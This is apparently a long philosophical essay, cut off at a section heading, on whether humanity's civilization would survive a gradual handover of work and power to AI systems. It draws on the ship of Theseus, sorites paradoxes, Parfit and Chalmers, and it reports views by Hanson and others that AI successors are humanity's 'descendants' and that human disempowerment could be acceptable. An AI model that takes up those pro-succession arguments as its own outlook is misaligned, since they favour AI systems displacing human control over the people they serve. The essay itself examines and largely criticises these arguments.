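# Gradual Replacement and the Ship of Theseus Problem for Civilizational Succession

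## The ship of Theseus and the argument for gradual succession

The ship of Theseus is an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after carpenters have replaced every plank, one at a time over many years. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently applied the puzzle to societies. In civilizational succession, a society's work, wealth and power pass from humans to AI systems, and some writers compare this to each human generation leaving the world to its children. Humanity has continued as past generations died, so perhaps our civilization could also continue through a slow handover to AI. But the handover might instead end our civilization without anyone being able to say when it ended.

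### Plutarch's ship

The story comes from Plutarch's *Theseus*, a life of the legendary Athenian king by a Greek biographer of the first and second centuries AD. Plutarch writes that the Athenians kept the thirty-oared galley in which Theseus had sailed out and returned safely. They replaced its old timbers with sound ones and preserved it until the time of Demetrius of Phalerum, who governed Athens from 317 to 307 BC. Philosophers cited the ship in a dispute about growth, over whether a thing that gains or loses material is still the same thing. Plutarch reports that some held the ship remained the same and others that it did not, and he takes no side.

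While its wood changed, the ship remained a thirty-oared galley in the care of one city, and each new timber went into an existing hull. The slowness of the repairs is therefore only one of several possible reasons to think that the ship survived.

### What "the same" means

André Gallois and Irem Kurtsal's *Identity Over Time* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005, revised in 2026) distinguishes qualitative identity from numerical identity. Two mugs from one production line that match in every detail are qualitatively identical, but they are still two mugs. A pan that was cold this morning and is hot now has changed its qualities, but it is numerically identical to the cold pan because it is the same pan. Persistence is numerical identity across time, which means being the same thing at two different times despite change. The dispute about the ship concerns persistence, since everyone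 agrees that the wood is different.

Numerical identity obeys a strict logic. Under the principle that philosophers call Leibniz's Law, if *a* and *b* are one thing, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. In symbols, with F standing for any property:

∀x∀y [x = y → ∀F(Fx → Fy)]

Gallois and Kurtsal use Leibniz's Law, which says that identical things share all their properties, to show that identity is transitive. If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. If *a* were not *c*, *b* would have a property that *a* lacked, that of being identical with *c*, and the law rules that out because *a* and *b* are the same thing. So if the ship each year is the same ship as the year before, the ship in the last year is the same ship as in the first, however many years have passed. Resemblance is not transitive. A woman may look much the same in each year's photograph as in the previous year's,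 yet at forty look nothing like the baby in the first picture.

Whether a civilization survives gradual replacement may also depend on what kind of thing it is. The philosopher Peter Geach held that things are never simply the same, only the same thing of some kind, and that they can be the same thing of one kind but not of another. On that view, a society of AI systems might be the same economy as ours, or even the same state, without being the same people. Many philosophers who reject Geach's view still distinguish kinds that a thing can stop belonging to while continuing to exist, as a person stops being a child, from kinds that it must belong to for as long as it exists. It is not obvious which kind "human civilization" is. If being human is a phase of our civilization, the civilization could continue without humans, but if being human is essential to it, a civilization without humans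 would be a different one, however gradual the change.

Here, a successor is anything that comes after something and takes its place, whether or not it continues the original. A descendant is a successor that does continue the original, such as a restaurant that changes hands but keeps its name, cooks and menu. A replacement is a successor that does not, such as a shoe shop that opens in the premises of a closed restaurant. Replacing a part, such as a plank, just means exchanging it for another, and leaves open what happens to the whole. Turnover is the exchange of a thing's parts, or of a group's members, over time.

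### A population with no original members

Human populations replace their members more completely than most ships replace their parts. Nabi Tajima, of the Japanese island of Kikaijima, died on 21 April 2018 at the age of 117. The Los Angeles Times (2018) described her as the last known person born in the 19th century. *Nabi Tajima*, a profile by LongeviQuest, which checks claims of extreme age, gives her birth date as 4 August 1900 and lists her as the last validated survivor from that year. Everyone alive in 1900 was born by the end of that year, so she was the last verified survivor of the human population of 1900. The oldest person now living, according to CP24's *World’s oldest person Ethel Caterham celebrates 117th birthday* (2026), was born on 21 August 1909. Somebody without papers could be older, but a survivor of 1900 would now be at least 125, which is beyond any age that researchers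 have verified.

In less than 120 years, humanity has replaced all its members, but hardly anyone would say that one humanity ended and another took over. States still keep treaties after everyone who signed them has died, and people speak of what "we" did in the First World War.

Tajima's family shows how the exchange works, with no moment at which one set of people left and another came in. On her last birthday she had nine children, 28 grandchildren, 58 great-grandchildren, 64 great-great-grandchildren and 14 great-great-great-grandchildren. The youngest of them lived at the same time as a woman who had been alive in 1900.

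### The argument in steps

The gradualist argument extends this pattern to AI:

1. A civilization survives a complete turnover of its members if the turnover is gradual and the old and new members overlap, meaning that they live and act together for a time.
2. A handover from humans to AI systems could be gradual, with a long overlap between them.
3. Therefore our civilization would survive such a handover, and the AI successors would be its descendants.

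The argument for gradual succession gains support when each step is considered separately. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system read its X-rays, a court later lets one draft routine orders, and some years afterwards a ministry lets one write its budget. None of these changes replaces a civilization. If society remains the same society through each change, then by transitivity the society at the first stage is the same as the one at the last, where humans hold no positions. The steps also need not involve any obvious wrong. One commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose their influence over society, can happen without violating anyone's property rights.

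The conclusion follows if the premises are true and AI systems can be members of a civilization. The weak point is the evidence for the premise about turnover, which comes from human history. Every complete turnover in that history has been gradual and overlapping, and has replaced humans with other humans, who were born to and raised by existing members. So we cannot learn from history whether gradual overlap was enough for a civilization to survive, or whether survival depended on something else that was always present. A gradualist needs a separate argument that gradual overlap is enough.

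Not everyone who applies the ship of Theseus to society expects society to survive the replacement. Max Ramsahoye's *The Ship of Theseus of the State* compares the state to a ship that has always replaced its crew as well as its planks, and is now replacing its human crew with AI agents. He attributes the state's past stability to the way societies reproduce themselves across generations, through fixed class positions, long-lived state institutions and mass socialization. He thinks replacing humans with AI agents threatens that continuity. He regards the loss of human control as inevitable, but leaves open whether the AI agents will act on human values.

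### Hanson on descent

The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to asserting the gradualist conclusion, and he has compared AI with future generations for more than a decade. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, Hanson (2012) noted that overlapping generations conflict more when change speeds up and lifespans stay constant or lengthen, because the old live to see the young gain power and dislike the values the young hold. He treated the fear of superior AI as an instance of this conflict. When he quoted Muehlhauser and Salamon on the superior beings with whom their lives might overlap, he inserted the word "descendants" in square brackets.

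Hanson defended that word in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a 2023 essay in Quillette. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of the person code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. For at least ten thousand years, he claims, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. People are now giving AI systems tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and markets, and AI systems that help to build better ones will tend to pass these tendencies on. Hanson concludes that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", and that fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake. He compares holding AI back to forbidding emigration into space for fear that the people living there might one day outnumber those on Earth.

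*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, objects to the definition. It points out that humans carry several lines of inheritance, and that AI systems would inherit from the cultural line while the DNA line might end. Calling them descendants without saying which line is meant hides a conflict between the two. The post adds that by Hanson's standard, the gut bacteria a person excretes would also count as descendants.

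The objection is fair, but a deeper problem remains even if cultural descent is what matters. Hanson's term "descendants" refers to where something came from. Latin has descendants, including French and Spanish, but it is still a dead language. A civilization could likewise leave heirs that carry much of its culture without being its continuation. Facts about which instincts natural selection favours also don't settle what people have reason to want.

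Hanson's better argument challenges his opponents' consistency. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, an April 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that human cultures are malleable, have changed enormously, and will soon change much faster. Our human descendants would therefore also be "unaligned" with us, meaning that their values would be very different from ours. He asks whether it can matter so much that AI descendants would come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting. Most respondents expected even unaligned humans to share far more of the respondents' values than unaligned AI would, but Hanson complains that they could not say much about why. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) makes the same argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superhuman AI would kill everyone.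 He says their reasoning would condemn any descendants that training or natural selection had changed.

Anyone who accepts distant human descendants as successors but rejects AI ones must name a difference between them and explain why it matters. This challenge gives the gradualist only limited support, because an opponent can answer it by doubting that very distant humans would continue our civilization either.

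### Barnett on generational turnover

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes a more cautious comparison in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), a thread he has added to over several years. In February 2024 he wrote that a catastrophe caused by AI would differ from an asteroid strike because other beings would replace humans. In April 2024 he wrote that he would be happy to grant AI systems some control of the future, just as he would grant it to human children who did not share his exact values.

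In another online exchange, Barnett develops the comparison by distinguishing "shumanity", the set of humans alive now, from "humanity", all the humans who could ever exist. Ordinary turnover destroys each shumanity, but humanity continues. Barnett says it is not obvious that AI destroying the present shumanity would be much worse, since in either case something new takes our place and carries on some form of value. He still thinks the deaths are bad in both cases.

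Barnett's claim is weaker than the gradualist conclusion. He defines humanity in a way that excludes AI systems, and he grants that human values might perish with us. He expects value to survive as an impartial utilitarian would count it, with the good of every being weighed equally. One could accept all this and still call the AI successors a replacement. Barnett's point would then be that a replacement need not be much worse than a continuation, which is a claim about how good the outcome is, not about whether anything persists.

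His critic replied that the next human generation shares our genes and culture, and so most of our values, far more reliably than AI systems are likely to. The critic added that living people have inherited obligations to past and future generations, and have no right to trade away the influence of future generations. Barnett answered that these AI systems would not be arbitrary minds, because human data and human training methods would shape them. Neither side offered measurements of how much of a culture such training can pass on, which is partly an empirical question.

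### Why the comparison appeals

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks why people come to believe that AI's replacement of humanity would be desirable, heroic or inevitable, a family of views he calls successionism. He answers that such views relieve distress. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they want to think of themselves as good. Many people grieve in advance over becoming obsolete, dread extinction, or want to be on the winning side of history. Long experience has also taught people to expect good things from technology. An idea that removes the tension will tend to spread whether or not it is true, and the idea that AI systems are our children removes a great deal of it because it casts the builder as a parent. Kulveit quotes versions of this idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote of "mind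 children", and from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning.

This is a plausible explanation for the comparison's popularity, though Kulveit offers no data for it. It does not refute these views, and he does not claim that it does. He says plainly that he thinks they are false and dangerous, but he sets aside the question of their truth for most of the essay. Hanson similarly attributes the other camp's alarm to an instinctive fear of strange and powerful others. Even if both explanations are correct, we are no closer to knowing whether AI successors would continue our civilization.

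In one of the counter-arguments in his appendix, Kulveit warns against defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable and then treating it as support for whatever succession is likely to come if nobody intervenes. The gradualist argument invites the same mistake. Its premise is that a handover to AI *could* be gradual and overlapping, and accepting that premise does not commit a reader to any view of the handover that is actually coming.

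### What the argument takes for granted

The three numbered lines leave out several assumptions. A gradualist must assume that many steps, none of which replaces a civilization, cannot add up to a replacement. Gradualists often support this with thought experiments in which surgeons exchange a brain's neurons for silicon chips one by one. They must therefore also assume that the person survives the operation, that its slowness helps explain why, and that a civilization resembles a brain in the relevant way.

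The argument also makes assumptions about societies directly. It assumes that a slow pace of social change protects something that a fast pace would destroy, and that living alongside humans would pass human culture on to AI systems, as it does to children. It treats an AI system that takes over the role of a judge or an engineer as a new member of society, when the system might only be filling a position that a member used to hold. If people approve of every stage, the gradualist takes their approval to cover the end point too, even one that the first generation would have rejected. The argument also has to hold if the displaced humans are still there, like the old planks in Thomas Hobbes's version of the puzzle, which someone saves and builds into a second ship.

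## Whether many small steps can add up to a replacement

The gradualist's assumption about small steps follows the pattern of the sorites paradox. Philosophers usually credit the first example to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a collection that is not a heap into one. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, and repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a million do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the name to *soros*, the Greek word for heap. In a sorites argument, the premise is that each of many steps is too small to matter, and the conclusion is that their sum does not matter.

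### The argument and its second premise

Suppose a handover takes 1,000 steps, and at each step AI systems replace one-thousandth of society's original human members. Stage 0 is today's society, and at stage 1,000 every member is an AI system. Let C(n) mean "the society at stage n is our civilization".

1. C(0).
2. For every n from 0 to 999, if C(n), then C(n + 1).
3. Therefore C(1,000).

The first premise is true by definition. Applying the second premise to 0 gives C(1), applying it to 1 gives C(2), and a thousand such inferences give the conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion and keeps ordinary logic must therefore reject the second premise.

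An argument from the transitivity of identity reaches the same conclusion and has the same weakness. It works only if neighbouring stages are strictly the same civilization. At each step, people usually notice something weaker, that the two stages do not differ in any way that matters. The philosopher Clas Weber points out in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that this weaker relation is not transitive, since a chain of small, irrelevant differences may add up to a relevant one.

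Still, the second premise is hard to deny, and the philosopher Crispin Wright explains why in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975). He calls a word tolerant if some amount of change is never enough, by itself, to affect whether the word applies. "Heap" seems tolerant of the loss of one grain. "Child" seems tolerant of one heartbeat's passing, because nobody is a child at one heartbeat and an adolescent at the next.

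Wright gives reasons why such words might need to be tolerant. People judge whether something is a heap by a casual look, so a change too small to notice that way should make no difference. With "child" the reason is social. Adults have duties that children lack, and it would be unfair for a single heartbeat to make so large a difference. When the law has to draw a sharp line, as with a minimum voting age, people feel that the line is artificial.

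"Our civilization" resembles "child" in this respect. Treaties, debts and obligations to past and future people may depend on whether a society is still the one that took them on. It would be absurd for a state's creditors to lose their claims because a few more AI systems had joined the population, and this supports the second premise.

Wright concludes that tolerance makes a word incoherent, not that the word applies all the way along a series. Anyone who applied "heap" consistently would end up calling a pinch of salt a heap. Nobody does this in practice, and Wright compares speakers to public-spirited taxpayers, whose tax system works partly because they don't exploit its loopholes. If "our civilization" is tolerant, then the gradualist's second premise is of a kind that leads to false conclusions in the cases we can check.

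Wright also considers a different reading of these words, on which they are not tolerant. It is as if two neighbouring countries had agreed that there is a border between them but not where it runs. No particular pace is the one that takes a walker across, but it does not follow that a walker in the first country will always still be there after one more pace. Wright thinks this picture makes vagueness look like laziness, when the vagueness of a word like "child" has a purpose. That may be right, but the example still separates the claim that nobody can point to the step that ended our civilization from the claim that every step preserved it. The gradualist needs the second claim, and our failure to find a decisive step supports only the first.

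There may also be a psychological reason why the premise seems safe. The philosopher Diana Raffman, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, suggests that we judge neighbouring stages in pairs. We will give stages 400 and 401 the same verdict when we compare them, but we may judge stage 401 differently when we compare it with stage 402. Raffman adds that when people working along a series change their verdict, they also reclassify some of the cases they have just accepted. People who decided at stage 700 that their civilization was gone might well say that it had already gone by stage 690. Critics object that this explains why the premise seems true without solving the paradox. Even so, the explanation is a reason to distrust the impression that each step of a handover is harmless.

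### What theories of vagueness imply for a handover

Rejecting the second premise has an awkward consequence. If it is not the case that every step preserves our civilization, then by classical logic some step does not:

¬∀n [C(n) → C(n + 1)] is equivalent to ∃n [C(n) ∧ ¬C(n + 1)]

So there is a last stage at which our civilization exists. Suppose it is stage 612. The society at stage 613 is then a different civilization, although it differs from the one at stage 612 in only one member in a thousand. That is hard to believe. Theories of vagueness are largely attempts to reject the second premise without accepting such a sharp boundary, or to explain why the boundary is less strange than it sounds. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular.

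Epistemicists accept the sharp boundary. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright 1995) describes their position as denying that there is any real indeterminacy or any region of borderline cases. On this view, "heap" has an exact cut-off that we cannot discover. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, holds that speakers' use of a word fixes its boundary in a way too complex for anyone to trace. He also holds that knowledge requires a margin for error. We can know that stage n is our civilization only if stage n + 1 is too, because otherwise our judgment at stage n would be right by luck. People living through a handover would therefore reach a stage, before their civilization ended, at which they could no longer know that it still existed.

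Many philosophers find it incredible that ordinary usage could set a boundary that no user could ever find. Epistemicism also has a particular problem with a handover, because more and more of the speakers would be AI systems. If they called their own society "our civilization", their usage might eventually give the phrase a new boundary. The sentence "our civilization survives" could then become true because its meaning had changed, whether or not our civilization had survived in today's sense.

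Supervaluationists reject the hidden boundary. They say we have never settled exactly what a vague word covers, and that several precise meanings fit our usage equally well. On one precise meaning, our civilization ends when fewer than half of its members are human, which happens at stage 501. On another it ends when fewer than a tenth are, at stage 901, and on a third when none are, at stage 1,000. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable precise meaning, and false if it is false on every one. "Some step ended our civilization" is true on all three meanings. "The step to stage 501 ended our civilization" is true on only one, so it is neither true nor false. The same goes for the claim about every other candidate step.

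This lets supervaluationists call the second premise false without identifying a decisive step. The resulting logic is strange, because it can be true that some step was decisive even though no particular step can truly be called the decisive one. The result also depends on which precise meanings are acceptable. A gradualist could propose a fourth, on which a civilization lasts as long as anyone carries on its institutions, whatever they are made of. If that meaning is also acceptable, it is no longer simply true that some step ended our civilization, and it becomes indeterminate whether stage 1,000 is still our civilization. Supervaluationism therefore shows that the lack of an identifiable decisive step does not prove that an all-AI society is our civilization, but it cannot settle whether it is.

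The degree theorist says that truth comes in amounts between 0 and 1. In the logic of the Polish philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional "if A, then B" is fully true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise it falls short of full truth by exactly as much as B falls short of A:

value of (if A, then B) = 1 − (value of A − value of B)

Suppose that "this society is our civilization" becomes 0.001 less true at every step, so that the value of C(n) is 1 − n/1,000. The value is 0.600 at stage 400 and 0.599 at stage 401, so the conditional linking the two stages is 1 − (0.600 − 0.599) = 0.999 true, as is each of the other 999 conditionals. The argument therefore goes from a fully true statement to C(1,000), whose value is 0, using only conditionals that are 0.999 true.

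The shortfalls add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. (These numbers are degrees of truth, not probabilities of independent events, so it would be a mistake to multiply the thousand factors of 0.999, which would give about 0.37.) Degree theorists disagree about what is wrong with the argument. If a valid argument only has to lead from fully true premises to a fully true conclusion, the argument is valid but its conditionals are not quite true. Kenton Machina proposed instead that a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise, which makes this argument invalid. On either account, a reader can find every step almost perfectly acceptable and still have no reason to accept the conclusion.

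This example assumes an even decline, but nobody has to believe that the first AI system in a hospital makes us a little less ourselves. Weber, discussing persons, suggests that identity may be fully preserved down to some vague threshold and become indeterminate only below it. In a handover, the first 600 steps might leave the degree of truth unchanged, and each of the next 400 might lower it by 0.0025. Critics also ask what a degree of truth is and what could justify one number over another. Some cases may have no ranking. For example, it is not clear whether a society with human courts and an AI economy is more or less our civilization than one with AI courts and a human economy.

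### The argument run backwards

The same reasoning works in reverse. Many people would say that the all-AI society at stage 1,000 is not our civilization. If we start from that premise and restore humans a thousandth at a time, the reasoning implies that the all-human society we end up with is not our civilization either.

1. C(1,000) is false.
2. For every n from 0 to 999, if C(n + 1) is false, then C(n) is false.
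3. Therefore C(0) is false.

The conclusion is that today's society is not our civilization. The second premise looks as reasonable as before, since bringing back one human in a thousand hardly seems enough to restore a lost civilization. It is also equivalent to the earlier premise in classical logic, where "if stage 400 is our civilization, so is stage 401" and "if stage 401 is not our civilization, neither is stage 400" are true or false together.

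A gradualist will answer that the conclusion is absurd, because stage 0 is our civilization by definition, and that the mistake must lie in the starting assumption about stage 1,000. A critic will keep that assumption and reject the second premise. The steps do not favour either side, because the second premise requires only that every stage get the same verdict as its neighbours. The verdict on the whole series therefore depends on which end we start from.

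Nobody disputes that today's society is a human society, or that a society without a single human member is not. Yet replacing one member in a thousand never seems to stop a society from being human. If that is always true, repeated replacements starting from today's society lead to the conclusion that an all-AI society is human, and the same reasoning in reverse, starting from the all-AI society, leads to the conclusion that ours is not. Both conclusions are false, so small steps do add up to a change in whether a society is human. The description "our civilization" may work differently, if being human is only a phase that our civilization passes through, but a gradualist would have to show this without relying on the smallness of the steps.

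A few philosophers accept the argument in one direction and reject it in the other. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler concluded that nothing is a heap and nobody is rich. The parallel conclusion, that there are no civilizations, would not help a gradualist, because AI systems would then have no civilization to continue.

### Parfit's spectra

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit applies this kind of reasoning to people. His Physical Spectrum is a range of possible operations. In one, surgeons replace 1% of the cells in his brain and body with exact duplicates. In others, they replace 50% or 99%. At the far end, scientists destroy his brain and body and then build a replica of him from new matter. Parfit assumes that in every case the person who wakes up has exactly his psychology.

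Parfit identifies three possible views of the range. There might be a critical percentage beyond which the patient dies and someone else wakes up. The patient might survive in every case. Or there might be no answer to whether he survives in the middle cases. Parfit says most people find it least implausible that the patient always survives, because his mind continues throughout.

The Combined Spectrum removes that option. Here the new cells are not duplicates, and each operation makes the patient more like the film star Greta Garbo at the age of 30. Near the beginning he acquires a few apparent memories of her life and starts to enjoy acting. Near the end only a few of his cells, memories and habits are left. At the end the scientists destroy him and make a replica of Garbo who has no connection with him and is plainly somebody else. So either there is a sharp borderline between two neighbouring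 cases, or the question of whether the resulting person is still the patient sometimes has no answer. Parfit finds the borderline very hard to believe in, because a few cells and one small psychological change would make the difference between life and death, and no evidence could show where it lay.

Parfit concludes that in the middle cases "will that person be me?" is an empty question. Someone who knows which cells the surgeons replaced, and how the patient's psychology has changed, knows everything there is to know. "It is me" and "it is someone else" are two descriptions of the same outcome. Parfit (1999) makes the same point in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, where he says that such questions are not about different possibilities.

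People resist this conclusion about themselves, but Parfit treats nations and clubs as clear examples of it. There may be nothing to justify saying either that a present club is the same as a past one or that it is a new club exactly like the old one. A civilization is more like a nation than a person in this respect. His view implies that someone at stage 500 of the handover who knew who was alive, who held power, and how much of the old culture remained would have no further fact to learn about whether our civilization still existed.

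A government could still draw a line and declare that the civilization ends when fewer than half its members are human. Parfit argues that such a line cannot have rational or moral significance. If the line is arbitrary, it would be irrational to regard the case just before it as ordinary survival and the case just after it as ordinary death. Asking the successors after the handover would not settle the matter either. Parfit says that who someone is "cannot be shown by who he thinks he is", and similarly, an AI society's belief that it was our civilization would not prove that it was.

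Parfit's view supports the gradualist less than it may seem to. Even if the question of identity is empty in the middle cases, the two ends still differ, since the Garbo replica is somebody else. This does not prove that a handover would end our civilization, either. Each spectrum is a range of alternative operations, not a series of stages in one process. Parfit contrasts the far end of the Physical Spectrum, where a body is destroyed and a replica built, with a ship that becomes entirely new through fifty years of piecemeal repairs. He says the repairs do not interrupt physical continuity, while the replication does.

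The two spectra help locate the disagreement about AI. If AI successors kept our culture and differed from us mainly in what they are made of, the series would resemble the Physical Spectrum, whose far end is open to dispute. If our values and practices disappeared along with the human members, it would be much more like the Combined Spectrum. Which comparison is closer depends on what the successors would be like, which we cannot learn by counting steps.

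### Whether the endpoints differ

A gradualist can object that critics are too quick to call the argument a sorites, or heap puzzle. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, make this objection about moving a human mind into an artificial brain. Their case covers both the speed of replacement and the distance between the old brain and the new one. On distance, they argue that a few microns seem harmless and each small increase seems as harmless as the last, and they infer that a person's survival does not depend on distance at all. They reject the comparison to the heap puzzle because in the heap puzzle everyone agrees that a large mound differs from a single grain, whereas the two sides in their case disagree about whether the ends of the series differ.

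The heap argument, or sorites, is a paradox only because we know independently that its conclusion is false. A critic who dismisses the argument for a gradual handover as "just a sorites" has assumed that an all-AI society is not our civilization, which is what a gradualist denies. To refute the argument, the critic needs a separate reason to think its conclusion is false.

But a gradualist cannot use the series as evidence either. The form of argument that leads to C(1,000) also leads to false conclusions about heaps, children and human societies. Even if its conclusion about our civilization were true, we would need other evidence to know that.

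Wiley and Koene also stipulate that the artificial brain is the same down to the last atom, whether it ends up microns or light-years from the original. They argue that, with nothing physical to distinguish the results, it would be extravagant to suppose that one contains the original person and another does not. A handover doesn't allow the same stipulation, because the societies at stage 0 and stage 1,000 differ in their members, their members' bodies, and perhaps much of what they value. The dispute is over whether these differences are the kind that ends a civilization.

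Wiley and Koene also argue that if survival gives way to replacement somewhere in the series, it must do so either at a sharp cut-off or through a gradual blend of the old identity and a new one, and that neither is defensible. Weber agrees that neither option is attractive but replies that we may have to accept one. The same choice arises with all vague words, including "heap". If their argument showed that a civilization survives a handover, it would also show that a single grain of sand is a heap, which we reject.

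### No decisive step and no replacement

The statement that no step in the handover is a replacement differs from the statement that no replacement occurred. The first is about each of the thousand stages compared with the one just before it, while the second is about stage 1,000 compared with stage 0. Philosophers of vagueness disagree about the first statement if we assume that stage 1,000 is not our civilization. Epistemicists say it is false because one unknown step was decisive. Supervaluationists also say it is false, but they don't identify any step as the decisive one. Degree theorists, given the even decline in the example, say it is 0.999 true of each step. None of them would infer the second statement from the first.

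French replaced Latin in Gaul through gradual changes, with parents and children understanding each other in every generation. A linguist who visited every twenty years and compared each generation only with the previous one would never have recorded a change of language. Annual reviews of a slow handover would miss a replacement in the same way if each one used the previous year as its baseline. They would find continuity every year whether or not our civilization was coming to an end, so they could not be evidence that it was surviving. A review with a fixed baseline could at least measure how far society had moved from stage 0, though someone would still have to judge which changes mattered.

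A critic of gradual succession therefore does not need to name the year in which our civilization would end, but does need a reason to think it would end at all. Some things survive a long series of small changes, as many people think Theseus's ship did.

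## What neuron-replacement thought experiments show

In the brain operation that gradualists often cite, each silicon chip gives the same output as the neuron it replaces for any input, so the patient keeps talking and acting as before. Most of the philosophers who discuss the operation want to know whether a silicon brain could have conscious experience, which is a different question from whether the patient would survive a series of such small changes.

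### The operation and its possible outcomes

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes a thought experiment in which surgeons first replace a single neuron with a silicon chip. The rest of the brain still runs on electrical and chemical signals, so the chip needs tiny converters to translate these signals into digital form and translate its output back. When the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. As the silicon region grows, it relies on biochemistry only at its edges, and eventually not at all. If other brain cells also affect the processing, the surgeons replace those too.

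The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used neuron replacement to argue against the philosopher John Searle, who denied that a machine could have a mind merely by simulating a brain. *Against Neural Chauvinism* (Cuda, 1985) quotes Searle as saying that such a machine would copy the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states. In *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, Pylyshyn (1980) asked Searle to imagine chips gradually replacing his brain cells. Searle would probably go on speaking exactly as before, but if his theory were right, he would at some point stop meaning anything by his words.

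In Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), a robot surgeon replaces an awake patient's brain with a computer simulation, one layer at a time. Before the surgeon removes each layer, the patient can press a button to switch briefly to its simulation and check that nothing feels different. When the skull is empty, the simulation gets a new body. Unlike Pylyshyn, Moravec was describing a way for people to survive as machines.

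In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described three ways the operation might turn out. In one, the chips support a mind as well as the neurons did, and the patient notices nothing. In another, the patient's experience shrinks while their behaviour stays normal. The patient is going blind and wants to tell the doctors, but hears their own voice report seeing a red object. In the third, the mind remains intact while the body gradually becomes paralysed, until the doctors conclude that the patient is brain-dead. Searle wanted to show that experience and behaviour can each exist without the other.

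Chalmers sets the third outcome aside because chips that leave a patient paralysed are not producing the outputs the neurons would have. His own argument is meant to rule out the second outcome.

### The fading qualia argument

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers argues that they depend on a system's functional organization, the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. A description of this organization lists the parts, their possible states, and the rules by which inputs and earlier states determine later states and outputs, but not what the parts are made of. Two systems in corresponding states are functional isomorphs if they share an organization in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do. Under Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, functional isomorphs have qualitatively identical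 experiences.

He argues for the principle by supposing that it is false and drawing out consequences that are hard to believe:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, has no experience at all.
2. A series of isomorphs connects the person with Robot, each with one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade away.
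4. It is very implausible that experience would vanish suddenly.
5. It is very implausible that experience would fade while the organization stayed the same.
6. So Robot probably does have experience.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron could eliminate vivid experience entirely, and putting the neuron back could restore it. Surgeons could narrow the decisive step to a few molecules. Chalmers argues that no known fundamental law contains a jump like this. Physical systems that react strongly to tiny changes still pass through the values in between.

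To test the idea of fading, Chalmers imagines Joe, a system halfway along the series. The original person is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow. Joe, at the same game, sees pale pink, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels only a twinge. As an isomorph, Joe still exclaims over the bright uniforms and may complain about the noise. He reasons as well as the original person does, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Experience also fades in ordinary life, for instance as people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, and a drowsy person does not usually insist on being wide awake. Chalmers says that in every familiar case, conscious beings who are rational and paying attention can judge their own experience fairly well.

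Unlike Joe, who is mistaken, Searle's patient knows that something has gone terribly wrong. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain could not hold this knowledge. The remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done in the original brain, where they helped produce thoughts about basketball. Unless beliefs can be independent of everything the brain does, the patient could not be amazed or want to cry out.

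Chalmers denies that the series of small steps is another heap argument, because he does not assume that if one system is conscious, the next must be too. He allows that experience might decline by degrees, then gives a separate reason to doubt that the middle cases could exist. A gradualist who points only to how small the steps are has no such reason. Chalmers accepts that fading qualia involve no contradiction, and argues only that they are unlikely in the actual world.

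### The dancing qualia argument

Even if Robot has experience, that experience might be of a different kind. For example, Robot might see blue wherever the person sees red. The systems in between could then see intermediate colours without being badly wrong about how vivid or varied their experience was, so Chalmers needs a second argument.

Suppose the silicon isomorph sees blue where the original sees red, and we compare systems with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of their neurons replaced. Ten unnoticeable changes in experience could not add up to a change from red to blue, so at least two adjacent systems, which differ in no more than a tenth of their parts, must have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons now build a silicon copy of the circuit in which the two differ, install it in the first of the pair as a backup, and add a switch between the old circuit and the new one.

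When someone flips the switch, a red apple on the person's desk looks blue to them, and when the switch is flipped back, the apple looks red again. But the functional organization is the same in both positions, so the person never reacts or forms the thought that something has changed. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistakes, because the change is large and sudden and the person is looking straight at it. If such unnoticed changes were possible, he adds, they might be happening to all of us now, since the molecules in our brains keep changing while their functions stay the same.

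The argument does not rule out very slight differences, such as two shades of dark red that nobody could tell apart. Chalmers originally found it the more convincing of the two arguments, but he later came to think the fading argument was stronger, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025).

### Whether a device could do a neuron's work

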